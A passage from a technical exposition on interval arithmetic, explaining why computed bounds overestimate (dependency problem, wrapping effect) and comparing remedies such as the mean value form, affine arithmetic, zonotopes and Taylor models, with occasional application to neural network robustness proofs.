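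The remedy for an undecided case depends on why the interval is wide. If the cause is rounding, more digits will help. *Computing hypergeometric functions rigorously* (2016) gives [0 ± 10¹²³] as an enclosure of π that is "correct but useless", and recommends raising the precision until the output is useful. If the cause is wide inputs, more digits change almost nothing, and one has to split the input box or find a better formula.

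### When the model is only approximate

Moore reports often hearing the objection that guaranteed bounds on the solution of equations have no real meaning in most applications, because the equations only approximate the physical process. According to this argument, it would make more sense to compute intervals that contain the solution with high probability.

It is true that an interval of width 10⁻⁶ around the solution of a wrong equation may be nowhere near the value an experiment would give. But a probable interval for the solution of the same equation is no closer to that value, so the proposal does not address the problem that motivates it. Moore himself replied that once someone has chosen a way of calculating with probable intervals, it is very hard to say in what sense the exact result lies in one with a certain probability, and what that probability is. He was not hostile to the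 idea, though, and mentioned encouraging experiments by a doctoral student, A. Chai, who calculated with means and variances instead of bounds.

He also answers with the story of the physicist who wrongly blamed rounding. The model was inadequate in that case, as the objection supposes, but the guarantee was still useful because it ruled out rounding and left the equations as a possible cause. The story supports using intervals to separate one source of error from another, but it does not show that they provide information about the physical process itself.

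For a neural network, the objection applies instead to the box, which someone has chosen as an approximation of the changes that inputs undergo in practice. The trained network is the thing under study, and its formula describes it exactly, apart from rounding in the machine that runs it.

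## Why the bounds come out too wide

The interval rules are exact for a single operation, but a formula that combines several operations often gives a result much wider than its true range. Even x − x, which is always 0, gives [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic bounds x² + x on [−1, 1] by adding the range of x², which is [0, 1], to the range of x, which is [−1, 1]. This gives [−1, 2], but the true range is [−1/4, 2], because the expression is lowest at x = −1/2. The sum could reach −1 only if x were 0 in the first term and −1 in the second. The calculation cannot exclude this combination, because an interval stores only two bounds and not which input produced which value. The result is therefore the exact range of a different function, x² + y, where x and y vary independently over [−1, 1].

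Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of one variable as if they varied independently, which can make the bounds too wide. This is called the *dependency problem*. Kearfott gives the example (x + 1)(x − 1) on [−2, 2]. The factors lie in [−1, 3] and [−3, 1], so the product rule gives [−9, 3], while the true range is [−1, 3]. The value −9 would require x = 2 in the first factor and x = −2 in the second.

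The dependency problem can prevent interval arithmetic from proving a true robustness claim. In the two-input network from the first section, again at (0.6, 0.2) but with a perturbation radius of 0.14, the margin of class A over class B never falls below 0.02, so the prediction cannot change. Interval arithmetic places the logit of A in [0.12, 0.68] and the logit of B in [0.1, 0.26], which gives a lower bound of 0.12 − 0.26 = −0.14 for the margin. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest logit of A, which requires x₁ = 0.46, with the highest logit of B, which requires x₁ = 0.74, and no single input can satisfy both.

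### When the bounds are exact

If a formula is continuous and each variable occurs in it only once, its natural interval extension is the exact range, apart from rounding. Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, credit this theorem to Moore. When an operation combines two parts of such a formula, the parts share no variables, so every value of one can occur with every value of the other. The interval rules return exactly the results of all these pairings, so if the intervals for the two parts are exact, the interval for their combination is too. Repeating this argument from the variables outwards covers the whole formula. Continuity guarantees that the range has no gaps, which an interval could not represent.

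Alefeld and Mayer illustrate the theorem with x/(1 − x) on [2, 3]. Evaluating this expression as written gives [2, 3] ÷ [−2, −1] = [−3, −1]. The equivalent formula 1/(1/x − 1) contains x only once and gives the true range, [−2, −3/2].

The converse of the theorem is false, as Kearfott notes, because the bounds can be exact even when a variable occurs more than once. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives x² + x the bounds [0, 2], which are exact because both terms are smallest at x = 0 and largest at x = 1. Repetition widens the bounds when increasing x raises one term and lowers the other, as happens here for x between −1 and 0.

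Rewriting an expression cannot always remove the excess width. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta prove this for x₁³ − x₁x₂ in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*. When x₁ ranges over [0, 1] and x₂ is a fixed number c between 1 and 3, the polynomial's minimum is −(2c/3)√(c/3). Interval versions of arithmetic operations and whole-number powers compute their endpoints by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking the smaller or larger of two numbers. No finite sequence of these steps produces that square root for every c, so no way of writing the polynomial with these operations is exact on every box. The range is still easy to find with calculus.

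The dependency problem also weakens a familiar law of algebra. For ordinary numbers, a(b + c) equals ab + ac. For intervals, the first expression gives a result that lies inside the second but may be narrower, because a occurs once on the left and twice on the right. In Kearfott's example,

[−1, 1] × ([−3, −2] + [2, 3]) = [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] = [−1, 1],

[−1, 1] × [−3, −2] + [−1, 1] × [2, 3] = [−3, 3] + [−3, 3] = [−6, 6].

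The value 6 on the second line requires a to be −1 in one product and 1 in the other. The two sides agree in some cases, such as when a is a single number or when b and c lie on the same side of zero. But multiplying out a bracket can widen the result. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for x(1 − x) and [−1, 1] for x − x², while the true range of both is [0, 1/4].

### The wrapping effect

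The single-occurrence theorem covers one output at a time. When a calculation has several outputs, interval arithmetic can give exact bounds on each of them and still lose information about how they are related.

Consider the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and turn it by 45 degrees about its centre. A point (x, y) moves to

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

Each variable occurs once in each formula, so the bounds on both coordinates, [−√2, √2], are exact. Together they form a box with sides √2 times as long as those of the original square. The rotated square touches the sides of this box only at their midpoints. The box's corner (√2, √2), for example, could come only from the point (2, 0), which is outside the original square.

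If the next step starts from the box, it turns the added corners too and encloses the result in a still larger box. Each turn multiplies the side length by √2. After eight turns, the true square is back in its original position, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long as the square's and 256 times its area. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and it arises when a calculation puts a box around a set of another shape at each step.

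In *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, Rump (1999) uses the same turn to show how wrapping magnifies rounding errors. The calculation starts from a single point, so the only uncertainty comes from rounding 1/√2. Over 100 turns, wrapping alone multiplies an early error by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so an error in the sixteenth digit grows to about 0.1.

Splitting a full turn into smaller steps makes the final box larger. Turning a square by a small angle θ, in radians, multiplies the side of its box by cos θ + sin θ, which is about 1 + θ. Over a full turn, eight steps multiply the side by 16, and as the number of steps increases, the total growth approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

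The reviewer of *Reducing the wrapping effect* (1996) points out that the wrapping effect does not depend on the precision of the arithmetic, and gives the set of points with |x₁| + 2|x₂| ≤ 2 as an example. The smallest box around this diamond, [−2, 2] × [−1, 1], has twice the diamond's area. Extra digits can shrink the starting box when its width comes from rounding, but they do not change the growth factor.

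### Growth over many steps

This often happens with differential equations, which give the rate at which a system changes. A program follows the system by advancing it in small time steps. After each step, an interval method finds a box that contains all the states the system may have reached, and the next step starts from that box. If the true set of states turns as it moves, the box can grow without limit.

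Moore tested this on a point that moves around a circle at one radian per unit of time. Any two exact solutions stay the same distance apart, so an initial error should not grow. But between times 3 and 9, the width of the ordinary interval bounds grew by a factor of 420. Wrapping over many small turns that add up to six radians would widen the bounds by a factor of e⁶ ≈ 403, so it explains nearly all of the growth.

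Moore reduced the factor to about 15 by letting the coordinate axes turn with the solution. The first program to do this made the bounds grow faster than before, because it substituted intervals for variables too early. Terms that should have cancelled became separate intervals, whose widths added up. Moore had to simplify the formulas by hand before the method worked.

Wrapping can occur without any visible rotation. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies a digital filter, which computes each output from the two before it and from recent inputs:

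xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + 0.047(uₙ₋₂ + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ).

The example starts from x₀ = 0 and x₁ in [1, 1.1], and every input u lies in [9.95, 10.05]. With random values from these intervals, the output settles near 14. But interval arithmetic gives bounds that are 117 wide after 10 steps, about 320,000 wide after 20, and about 4 × 10¹⁷⁰ wide after 500.

The minus sign causes the difference. In the actual filter, the term −0.9xₙ₋₂ counteracts the term 1.8xₙ₋₁, so old disturbances shrink by a factor of about 0.95 per step. Interval subtraction adds widths, so the widths follow the rule with +0.9 instead of −0.9 and grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step. The two previous outputs are closely related, but the box that holds them allows one to be high while the other is low.

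### Gaussian elimination

The standard method for solving a system of linear equations removes one unknown at a time by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others. Each new coefficient has the form a − bc/d, where a, b, c and d are earlier coefficients. The same few coefficients therefore affect many later ones, which the method then subtracts from each other.

Subtracting two numbers often cancels an error they share. Suppose two coefficients are 5 + e and 3 + e, where e is the same unknown error between −0.01 and 0.01. Their difference is exactly 2. Interval arithmetic represents the coefficients as [4.99, 5.01] and [2.99, 3.01], which doesn't record that the error is shared, so subtracting them adds the widths of the intervals and gives [1.98, 2.02].

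Moore reported in 1968 that, in experiments with large matrices, the interval method gave bounds about as pessimistic as those of John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, even though it did more computation and took the particular matrix into account. Von Neumann and Goldstine had estimated, without looking at the particular matrix, how much accuracy could be lost to rounding. For matrices with 15, 50 and 150 rows, they expected to lose 8, 10 and 12 decimal digits, so a ten-digit machine would leave no digit certain for 50 rows. Actual errors were often much smaller.

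In a 1999 experiment, Rump measured this growth on random matrices with entries between −1 and 1, using arithmetic with about 16 digits. The table gives the radius (half the width) of the coefficient left in the last equation after elimination has removed all the other unknowns. For the right-hand column, Rump first multiplied the matrix by an approximate inverse, which leaves almost nothing to eliminate.

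| Equations | Radius, direct elimination | Radius, after multiplying by an approximate inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 30 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 40 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50 | 0.028 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 60 | Failed | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At 60 equations, every number the program could have divided by had an interval containing zero, so it had to stop. Ordinary elimination would typically lose only about three of the 16 digits on these matrices, because their condition numbers, which measure how sensitive a solution is to small relative changes in the data, were all below 1,000. Rump attributes the failure to the sheer number of operations. These bounds also worsen faster as the system grows than Moore's comparison would suggest, although the radius of one coefficient is not quite the same measure as the accuracy of a whole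 inverse.

### How the excess shrinks with the input

Narrower inputs give less overestimation. Alefeld and Mayer state that, under mild conditions, the natural interval extension gives bounds whose distance from the true ones is at most a constant times the width of the input. Mathematicians call this *first-order* convergence. If the input is ten times narrower, the guaranteed limit on the overestimation is ten times smaller.

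For x − x² on an interval of radius r around 1/2, the true range is [1/4 − r², 1/4], but the natural interval extension gives [1/4 − 2r − r², 1/4 + 2r − r²].

| r | True range | Computed interval | Computed width ÷ true width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.24, 0.25] | [0.04, 0.44] | 40 |
| 0.01 | [0.2499, 0.25] | [0.2299, 0.2699] | 400 |
| 0.001 | [0.249999, 0.25] | [0.247999, 0.251999] | 4,000 |

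As r decreases, the computed interval shrinks steadily, but the true range shrinks faster because the function is almost flat near its peak. The computed interval therefore gets wider relative to the true range. It is still narrow enough at r = 0.01 to prove that x − x² stays below 0.3. However, the natural interval extension gives a poor estimate of how much the function varies near 1/2 at any r. A good estimate requires a formula whose excess shrinks with the square of the input interval's width.

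### Why no fast method is always exact

There is almost certainly no fast method that always finds the exact range, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A. A. Gaganov proved in a 1981 Leningrad master's thesis that finding the exact range is NP-hard even for polynomials. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, including thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems for which nobody knows one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

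In the problem Kreinovich and Kosheleva study in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, the input is a polynomial, written with additions, subtractions, multiplications and rational constants, and an interval with rational endpoints for each variable. The number of variables is unlimited. The problem is hard even for polynomials of degree two.

The proof for degree two encodes the problem of dividing a list of positive whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ into two groups with equal sums. Let each xᵢ range over [−sᵢ, sᵢ], and consider the variance of x₁, …, xₙ, which is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The average of the squares is largest when every xᵢ is sᵢ or −sᵢ. The variance can reach this maximum only if the xᵢ also add up to zero, in which case their signs divide the list into two groups with equal sums. For 1, 2 and 3, the variance reaches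 the maximum of 14/3 at 1, 2, −3. For 1, 1 and 3, no choice of signs gives zero, and the variance reaches only 32/9 instead of 33/9. Computing the upper end of the variance's range would therefore show whether the list can be divided this way.

Accepting a somewhat wider interval does not make the problem easy either. Kreinovich and Kosheleva prove that, for any fixed factor k above 1, it is NP-hard to find an enclosure at most k times as wide as the true range. They raise the variance to a high power, which magnifies the small gap between solvable and unsolvable puzzles until it exceeds k. Because this produces a polynomial of high degree, they leave open whether the result holds for every k when the degree is two. Kreinovich and Shary (2025), in *Estimating the range of a polynomial on an interval with relative accuracy*, instead use relative accuracy ε and prove that the problem is NP-hard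 when ε is at most 1 and that a fast method exists when ε is greater than 1.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. Lakeyev and Kreinovich (1995) argue this for small input intervals in *If Input Intervals Are Small Enough, Then Interval Computations Are Almost Always Easy*. If a function only rises or only falls in each variable, evaluating it at two suitable corners of the box gives its exact range. However, *Checking Monotonicity Is NP-Hard* (Ponwuk, Longpré and Kreinovich, 2013) shows that finding out whether a function behaves this way can be just as hard.

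### Telling overestimation from real sensitivity

A wide result may mean that the output really does vary a lot, or only that the bounds are loose. Sampling can often distinguish the two. Evaluate the formula at several points of the input box and note the smallest and largest values. They form an *inner range*, which the true range must contain if the formula is continuous. The true range therefore lies between the inner range and the enclosure. (A sampled value may itself contain rounding error, so a rigorous inner range needs an interval evaluation at each point.)

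Interval arithmetic gives the enclosure [−1, 2] for x² + x on [−1, 1]. At the points −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the function's values are 0, −0.25, 0, 0.75 and 2. The upper bound is exact because the function reaches 2 at x = 1. The lower bound is at most 0.75 too low, since the function reaches −0.25 at x = −0.5.

Revol applies the same test to the filter. Running it separately for the four combinations of extreme values, with u held constant in each run, gives outputs that differ by only about 1%. Letting u change from step to step would widen the true range somewhat, but the range would stay bounded because the effects of old disturbances die out, so the width of 10¹⁷⁰ is almost entirely overestimation.

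If the inner range is much narrower than the enclosure, the samples may simply have missed the extreme values. Subdivision can then help to settle the question. Cut the input box into pieces, evaluate the formula on each, and take the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. This leaves the true range unchanged, so any width that disappears was overestimation. For x² + x on [−1, 1], equal pieces give:

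| Pieces | Enclosure | Excess at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 2] | 0.75 |
| 2 | [−1, 2] | 0.75 |
| 4 | [−0.75, 2] | 0.5 |
| 8 | [−0.5, 2] | 0.25 |
| 16 | [−0.375, 2] | 0.125 |

Splitting the interval in two does not tighten the bounds, because interval arithmetic on the piece [−1, 0] still combines x² = 0 with x = −1. The excess width still comes from the method, not from the function. From four pieces on, halving the width of the pieces halves the excess, as first-order convergence predicts.

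Both tests become harder with many variables. Cutting each of n intervals in half produces 2ⁿ boxes, and each box has 2ⁿ corners to sample. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs, a search for adversarial perturbations replaces blind sampling. The lowest margin it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, while the interval bound is a lower limit. If the two are far apart, the search may have missed the true minimum or the bound may be too loose.

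For linear systems, Rump proves a theorem that limits the overestimation without any need for sampling. The method computes an approximate solution and encloses its error in the sum of two intervals, Z and Δ. Each end of the computed enclosure exceeds the true range by at most the width of Δ. Δ is usually narrow because it is the product of two quantities that are usually small. If the enclosure is wide even though Δ is narrow, the system itself is sensitive. The theorem assumes that the uncertain coefficients vary independently. If the same measured quantity determines several coefficients, the true range may be narrower than even the inner bounds suggest.

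## How to tighten the bounds on a formula

When bounds are too wide to settle a question, one can rewrite the formula, split the input box into smaller boxes, or use an arithmetic that stores more than two numbers for each quantity. The formula x − x² on [0, 1] is simple enough to illustrate all three methods. Its true range is [0, 1/4], but its natural interval extension gives [−1, 1] because of the dependency problem.

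### Rewriting the formula

Completing the square turns x − x² into 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², which contains x only once. For x in [0, 1], x − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2] and its square in [0, 1/4], so the result is [0, 1/4], the exact range. This requires a dedicated interval square operation, because multiplying [−1/2, 1/2] by itself gives [−1/4, 1/4], which widens the result to [0, 1/2]. Any quadratic in one variable can be rewritten this way, since ax² + bx + c = a(x + b/(2a))² + c − b²/(4a).

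Rewriting the formula adds nothing to the running time, so it is worth trying first. Even a form that only partly tightens the bounds, such as x(1 − x), which gives [0, 1], can help. Moore notes that the form of an expression also affects the actual rounding error, and suggests using intervals to search for the form with the smallest error.

But someone has to find the better formula, which is rarely practical for a program with hundreds of operations. Some polynomials, such as x₁³ − x₁x₂, also have no form that gives exact bounds on every box.

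### Cutting the box into pieces

Evaluating x − x² as written on ten equal pieces of [0, 1] and combining the results gives [−0.1, 0.35], and a hundred pieces give [−0.01, 0.26]. Each end lies outside the true range, [0, 0.25], by the width of one piece, so each further correct digit takes ten times as many evaluations. Moore showed that with enough pieces, and enough digits in the arithmetic, the bounds on any formula built from the four basic operations come as close to the true range as one likes.

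The pieces can differ in width. To prove that x − x² stays below 0.3 on [0, 1], a program can halve the interval, then keep halving only the pieces on which the formula's computed upper bound is still 0.3 or more. It finishes with 15 pieces. The widest is [0, 1/4], and the narrowest are six pieces of width 1/32 near the peak.

Splitting each variable's range into ten pieces produces a million boxes for a formula in six variables, so a method that needs fewer pieces is useful.

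### The mean value form

The mean value theorem of calculus says that if f is differentiable on an interval X, and x and c are two points of X, then

f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c)

for some point ξ between x and c. We don't know ξ, but it lies in X, so an interval F′(X) that encloses the derivative on all of X must contain f′(ξ). Therefore f(x) lies in

f(c) + F′(X) × (X − c)

for every x in X. This is the *mean value form*, and c is usually the midpoint of X. With several variables, there is one such product for each variable, with the corresponding partial derivative.

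For x − x² on [0, 1], the midpoint is 1/2, where the function is 1/4. The derivative 1 − 2x lies in [−1, 1], and X − c is [−1/2, 1/2]. The result is 1/4 + [−1/2, 1/2] = [−0.25, 0.75]. That is still far too wide, but the bounds improve much faster when we cut the interval into pieces:

| Pieces | Natural interval extension | Mean value form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−0.25, 0.75] |
| 10 | [−0.1, 0.35] | [−0.0025, 0.2575] |
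| 100 | [−0.01, 0.26] | [−0.000025, 0.250075] |

Using ten times as many pieces now reduces the excess a hundredfold. To see why, let r be half the width of X and let F′(X) = [m, M]. Suppose m is at least 0. The function then rises by at least mr between c and the right end of X, so its maximum is at least f(c) + mr. The computed upper bound is f(c) + Mr, which is too high by at most (M − m)r. If m is negative and M positive, the computed upper bound is at most f(c) + (M − m)r, and the true maximum is at least f(c), so the excess is again at most (M − m)r. The remaining cases are mirror images. Since M − m is the width of an interval evaluation of the derivative, it shrinks in proportion to r, and (M − m)r shrinks in proportion to r². Mathematicians call this *second-order* convergence.

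A program can compute (M − m)r without knowing the true range, so it can calculate a limit on its overestimation. On the piece [0.4, 0.5], for instance, the derivative lies in [0, 0.2] and r is 0.05, so neither bound can be off by more than 0.01. The upper bound is off by 0.0075. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, proves a sharper version of this limit for any number of variables.

With the mean value form, the proof that x − x² stays below 0.3 needs four pieces instead of 15. This advantage grows as the claimed bound gets closer to the function's true maximum. To prove that the function stays below 0.251, the natural interval extension needs pieces narrower than 0.001 near the peak, while the mean value form needs pieces no narrower than 0.036. Neumaier describes the same problem in programs that search for a minimum, which end up with a cluster of tiny undecided boxes around it. According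 to an analysis by Kearfott and Du that he cites, first-order bounds leave more and more of these boxes as the boxes shrink. With second-order bounds, the number of boxes hardly depends on their size, but it still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Two refinements require little extra computation. The first checks the sign of the derivative. If F′(X) doesn't contain both positive and negative numbers, the function only rises or only falls on X, so its values at the two ends give the exact range. This is true of all ten pieces of [0, 1], so the check gives exactly [0, 1/4]. The second refinement replaces the derivative with the slope (f(x) − f(c))/(x − c). For our example with c = 1/2, the slope simplifies to 1/2 − x, whose range is half as wide as the derivative's, and the result on the undivided interval is [0, 1/2].

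On wide boxes, the mean value form can give looser bounds than the natural interval extension. Neumaier's example is 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1], whose true range is about [0.476, 1.003]. The natural interval extension gives [0.476, 1.111], while the slope version of the mean value form gives an interval extending from below 0 to above 2. It is therefore sensible to compute both and keep their intersection, which also encloses the true range. For x − x² on [0, 1], intersecting the mean value form with the bounds from x(1 − x) gives [0, 0.75], which is tighter than either.

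### Affine arithmetic

*Affine arithmetic* tracks dependency at every step, whereas the mean value form handles it only at the end, for the formula as a whole. Affine arithmetic represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of *noise symbols* ε₁, ε₂, …, which stand for unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same symbol share that source of uncertainty.

For x in [0, 1], we write x = 1/2 + (1/2)ε₁. Squaring gives

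x² = 1/4 + (1/2)ε₁ + (1/4)ε₁².

The last term isn't a multiple of a noise symbol, so we have to replace it. Since ε₁² lies in [0, 1], the term lies in [0, 1/4], which we can write as 1/8 + (1/8)ε₂ with a fresh symbol ε₂. This gives

x² = 3/8 + (1/2)ε₁ + (1/8)ε₂,

x − x² = 1/8 − (1/8)ε₂.

The two linear terms in ε₁ cancel, which gives the exact range, [0, 1/4]. Programs often use a simpler rule for products that uses only the leftover term's largest possible size and ignores its sign. That rule puts (1/4)ε₁² in [−1/4, 1/4], so x − x² becomes 1/4 − (1/4)ε₂, or [0, 1/2].

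We can add, subtract and multiply by known constants exactly by working on the coefficients. Every other operation needs a linear approximation, plus a new symbol whose coefficient is at least as large as the approximation's error. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) shows how much the choice of approximation matters. For √x on [0.25, 1.75], the error bound is 0.15 with a simple line and 0.0466 with the best one. The method loses information when it adds the new symbol. In our example, ε₂ is a function of ε₁, but later steps treat the two as independent.

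Rounding needs more care than with intervals. Rounding a coefficient up or down would change how the quantity relates to every other quantity that contains the same symbol, so neither direction is safe. Instead, the program has to add up all the rounding errors of an operation and make the total the coefficient of a new symbol.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate the gain with the product of

x = 30 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ and y = 20 + 3ε₁ + ε₃.

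Interval arithmetic multiplies [24, 36] by [16, 24] and gets [384, 864]. In affine arithmetic, the shared symbol contributes −80ε₁ and +90ε₁, which nearly cancel, and the result is [496, 704]. The true range is [512, 675]. (They give its lower end as 528, but setting all three symbols to −1 gives 32 × 16 = 512.)

### Zonotopes

Several affine forms together describe a *zonotope*, the set of points they can produce as each noise symbol varies independently over [−1, 1]. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon symmetric about its centre, with at most two sides for each symbol. A box is the special case in which every quantity has its own symbol.

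In our example, the forms for x and x² describe the parallelogram between the lines y = x and y = x − 1/4 for x from 0 to 1. It contains the whole curve y = x² and has a quarter of the area of the box [0, 1] × [0, 1]. But the parallelogram extends down to y = −1/4, so the affine form gives x² the bounds [−1/4, 1], which are looser than the interval bounds [0, 1]. Because affine forms can loosen the bounds on a single quantity in this way, programs often store an ordinary interval alongside each form.

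Any linear operation on a zonotope, including rotation, gives another zonotope. Rotating the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] eight times by 45 degrees therefore gives the original square, apart from rounding, whereas using boxes gave a region with 256 times the area. This also makes zonotopes useful for neural networks, whose layers are mostly linear.

Affine arithmetic has second-order convergence, like the mean value form. Stolfi and de Figueiredo estimate that interval arithmetic needs on the order of 1/δⁿ evaluations to approximate a function of n variables to within a tolerance δ. Affine arithmetic needs on the order of 1/δⁿᐟ² if the program keeps the zonotopes instead of converting them to boxes. For four variables and a tolerance of 0.01, this reduces the number of evaluations from about 10⁸ to about 10⁴. Each evaluation takes longer, however, because every operation has to process all the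 symbols in its operands, and every nonlinear operation adds a symbol. In long calculations, the program eventually has to merge symbols, which again discards some of the relations between quantities.

### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* replaces the linear form with a polynomial of a chosen degree in the inputs and adds an interval, the *remainder*, that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. Neumaier traces the idea to mathematical physicists who used it in computer-assisted proofs around 1980. The physicist Martin Berz and his group popularised it from 1996 and gave it its present name.

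To add two Taylor models, a program adds the polynomials and the remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials, keeps the terms up to degree d, and computes the new remainder by adding bounds on the higher-degree terms and on the products that involve the old remainders. For functions such as the exponential, it uses the Taylor series and a bound on the terms beyond degree d.

A Taylor model of degree two gives x − x² = 1/4 − s²/4 with no remainder, where x = 1/2 + s/2 and s is in [−1, 1]. Evaluating this polynomial with intervals gives exactly [0, 1/4].

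Taylor models help most when large terms cancel. Neumaier's example is

1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²),

which is always 0. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], the natural interval extension gives about [−0.20, 0.22], and the slope version of the mean value form gives [−0.04, 0.04]. In a Taylor model of degree three, all the polynomial terms cancel, and only a remainder of about [−0.0002, 0.0002] is left.

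Without such cancellation there is little to gain, and expanding a formula can even loosen its bounds. For (1 + x)⁴ on the same interval, the natural interval extension gives the exact range, [0.6561, 1.4641], but multiplying out the bracket first gives [0.5359, 1.4641]. Wide boxes are also a problem because the remainder may grow quickly. *Polynomial Inclusion Functions* notes that one then has to raise the degree or split the box, and that for some functions only splitting helps.

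Even if the remainder is tiny, the program has to find the range of the polynomial. If it evaluates the polynomial with intervals, the bounds converge only to second order, whatever the degree. Bounding the quadratic part exactly would give third-order convergence, but may require solving up to 3ⁿ systems of linear equations for n variables. Neumaier thinks no simple method is likely to do better, because computing third-order bounds in many variables would mean solving an NP-hard problem.

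Storage also grows quickly. A polynomial of degree d in n variables can have (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. For ten variables, that is 66 coefficients at degree two and 184,756 at degree ten.

### Changing the coordinates

Taylor models do not prevent the wrapping effect. The remainder is a box, and each step of a long calculation has to enclose the image of that box in a new one. Neumaier shows that under repeated 45-degree rotations the remainder grows by a factor of √2 per rotation, as an ordinary box does, even if it starts as only rounding error.

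His second example is a system in which each step replaces u and v by

u′ = 6.2u − 3.8v and v′ = 6.3u − 3.7v.

If u and v both have intervals of width w, both new intervals have width 10w, since 6.2 + 3.8 and 6.3 + 3.7 are both 10. Over many steps, however, the true errors only about double each time. The remedy is to measure the errors along different axes. If we write the point (u, v) as p times (1.9, 2.1) plus q times (2, 3), the same step becomes

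p′ = 2p and q′ = q/2.

Neither new coordinate mixes p with q, so a box in these coordinates stays a box, and the bounds grow no faster than the true errors. Converting back to u and v adds some width, but only once, at the end.

Most systems change their behaviour as they move, so a program has to keep choosing new axes. Moore let the axes turn with the solution. The simplest rule is to get the new axes by moving the old ones exactly as the system does. But if errors grow much faster in one direction than in others, all the axes gradually turn towards that direction, and a small new error then has huge coordinates. Rudolf Lohner's program AWA avoids this by keeping the axes at right angles. Berz's program COSY uses *shrink wrapping*, which regularly enlarges the set of starting values just enough to absorb the remainder and then resets the remainder to zero. Neumaier expects this to suffer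 from the same weakness as the simplest rule.

Neumaier also reports a comparison of two programs, AWA and COSY-VI, on the orbit of an asteroid. Kyoko Makino, who developed COSY-VI, tuned the settings of both. COSY-VI overestimated about 1,000 times less per revolution than AWA but took about 60 times as much computing time. AWA completed only about three revolutions, at which point the bounds from COSY-VI were still too narrow to see on a plot. The test favoured COSY-VI because errors in such an orbit grow at similar rates in all directions. In 2002, outsiders could not repeat the test because they could not yet obtain COSY-VI.

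For systems of linear equations, a similar change is called *preconditioning*. To solve Ax = b, we compute an approximate inverse R of A in ordinary arithmetic and multiply both sides by it to get (RA)x = Rb. In each equation, one unknown now has a coefficient close to 1 and the others have coefficients close to 0, so elimination subtracts very little. R does not have to be accurate, because multiplying by any invertible matrix leaves the solution unchanged. However, intervals must enclose the entries of RA and Rb. Rump used this step to keep the bounds narrow in the experiment with random matrices.

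Moore describes a related method by Eldon Hansen for inverting a matrix A. Let R be an approximate inverse of A, and let E = I − RA, where I is the identity matrix. If E is small enough, the exact inverse of A is (I + E + E² + …)R. The powers of E shrink so fast that a few terms are enough, and intervals are needed only to bound the small remainder.

Preconditioning works less well if the coefficients are wide intervals. Each entry of RA combines a whole column of A, so the same uncertain coefficient now appears in several equations, which brings back the dependency problem.

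### Which method to try first

Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018), in *Implementation of Taylor Models in CORA 2018*, compared the methods on 14 benchmark formulas using their MATLAB toolbox CORA, and no method was best on all of them. For the sine on [0, π/2], interval arithmetic gave the exact range, [0, 1], while affine arithmetic gave [−0.16, 1.26] and a Taylor model of degree three gave [−0.12, 1.34]. For 0.1x³ − 0.5x² + 1 on [0, 6], whose true range is about [−0.85, 4.6], the Taylor model gave the tightest bounds, [−4.4, 6.4], followed by affine arithmetic with [−6.2, 10.9] and interval arithmetic with [−17, 22.6].

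The benchmark "turbine1", a formula with three inputs, shows the benefit of combining methods. The excess is given as a percentage of the width of the true range.

| Method | Excess at the lower end | Excess at the upper end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 241% | 2.7% | 0.3 ms |
| Affine arithmetic | 206% | 185% | 30 ms |
| Taylor model, degree 5 | 20% | 62% | 72 ms |
| Taylor model, degree 10 | 2.3% | 50% | 124 ms |
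| Intervals and Taylor model of degree 5, intersected | 20% | 2.7% | 75 ms |
| Intervals and Taylor model of degree 10, intersected | 2.3% | 2.7% | 127 ms |

Adding interval arithmetic takes only a few milliseconds and removes almost all the excess at the upper end. Althoff and colleagues conclude that running several simple methods and intersecting their results is usually better than using a single precise one. CORA ignored rounding errors, though, so these figures can be used to compare the widths of the bounds but not to prove anything about the formulas. Proofs require a program that rounds safely. *Taylor Models*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, provides an implementation whose correctness a computer has checked.

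When the computable limit on the overestimation is too large, Neumaier suggests moving to a method that takes more computation by raising the degree by one, then intersecting the new result with the old. The process stops when the bounds are good enough, or when raising the degree again no longer reduces the limit by at least half.

The table lists the methods in the order to try them on a formula with n variables. With one or two variables, splitting can come second, since it is easy to program and the number of pieces stays manageable. For linear systems and calculations that repeat a step many times, a change of coordinates comes first.

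| Method | Cost | How the excess shrinks as the box narrows | What it handles well | What goes wrong in many dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewriting | None at run time | No excess if each variable occurs once | Short formulas | A better formula is hard to find or does not exist |
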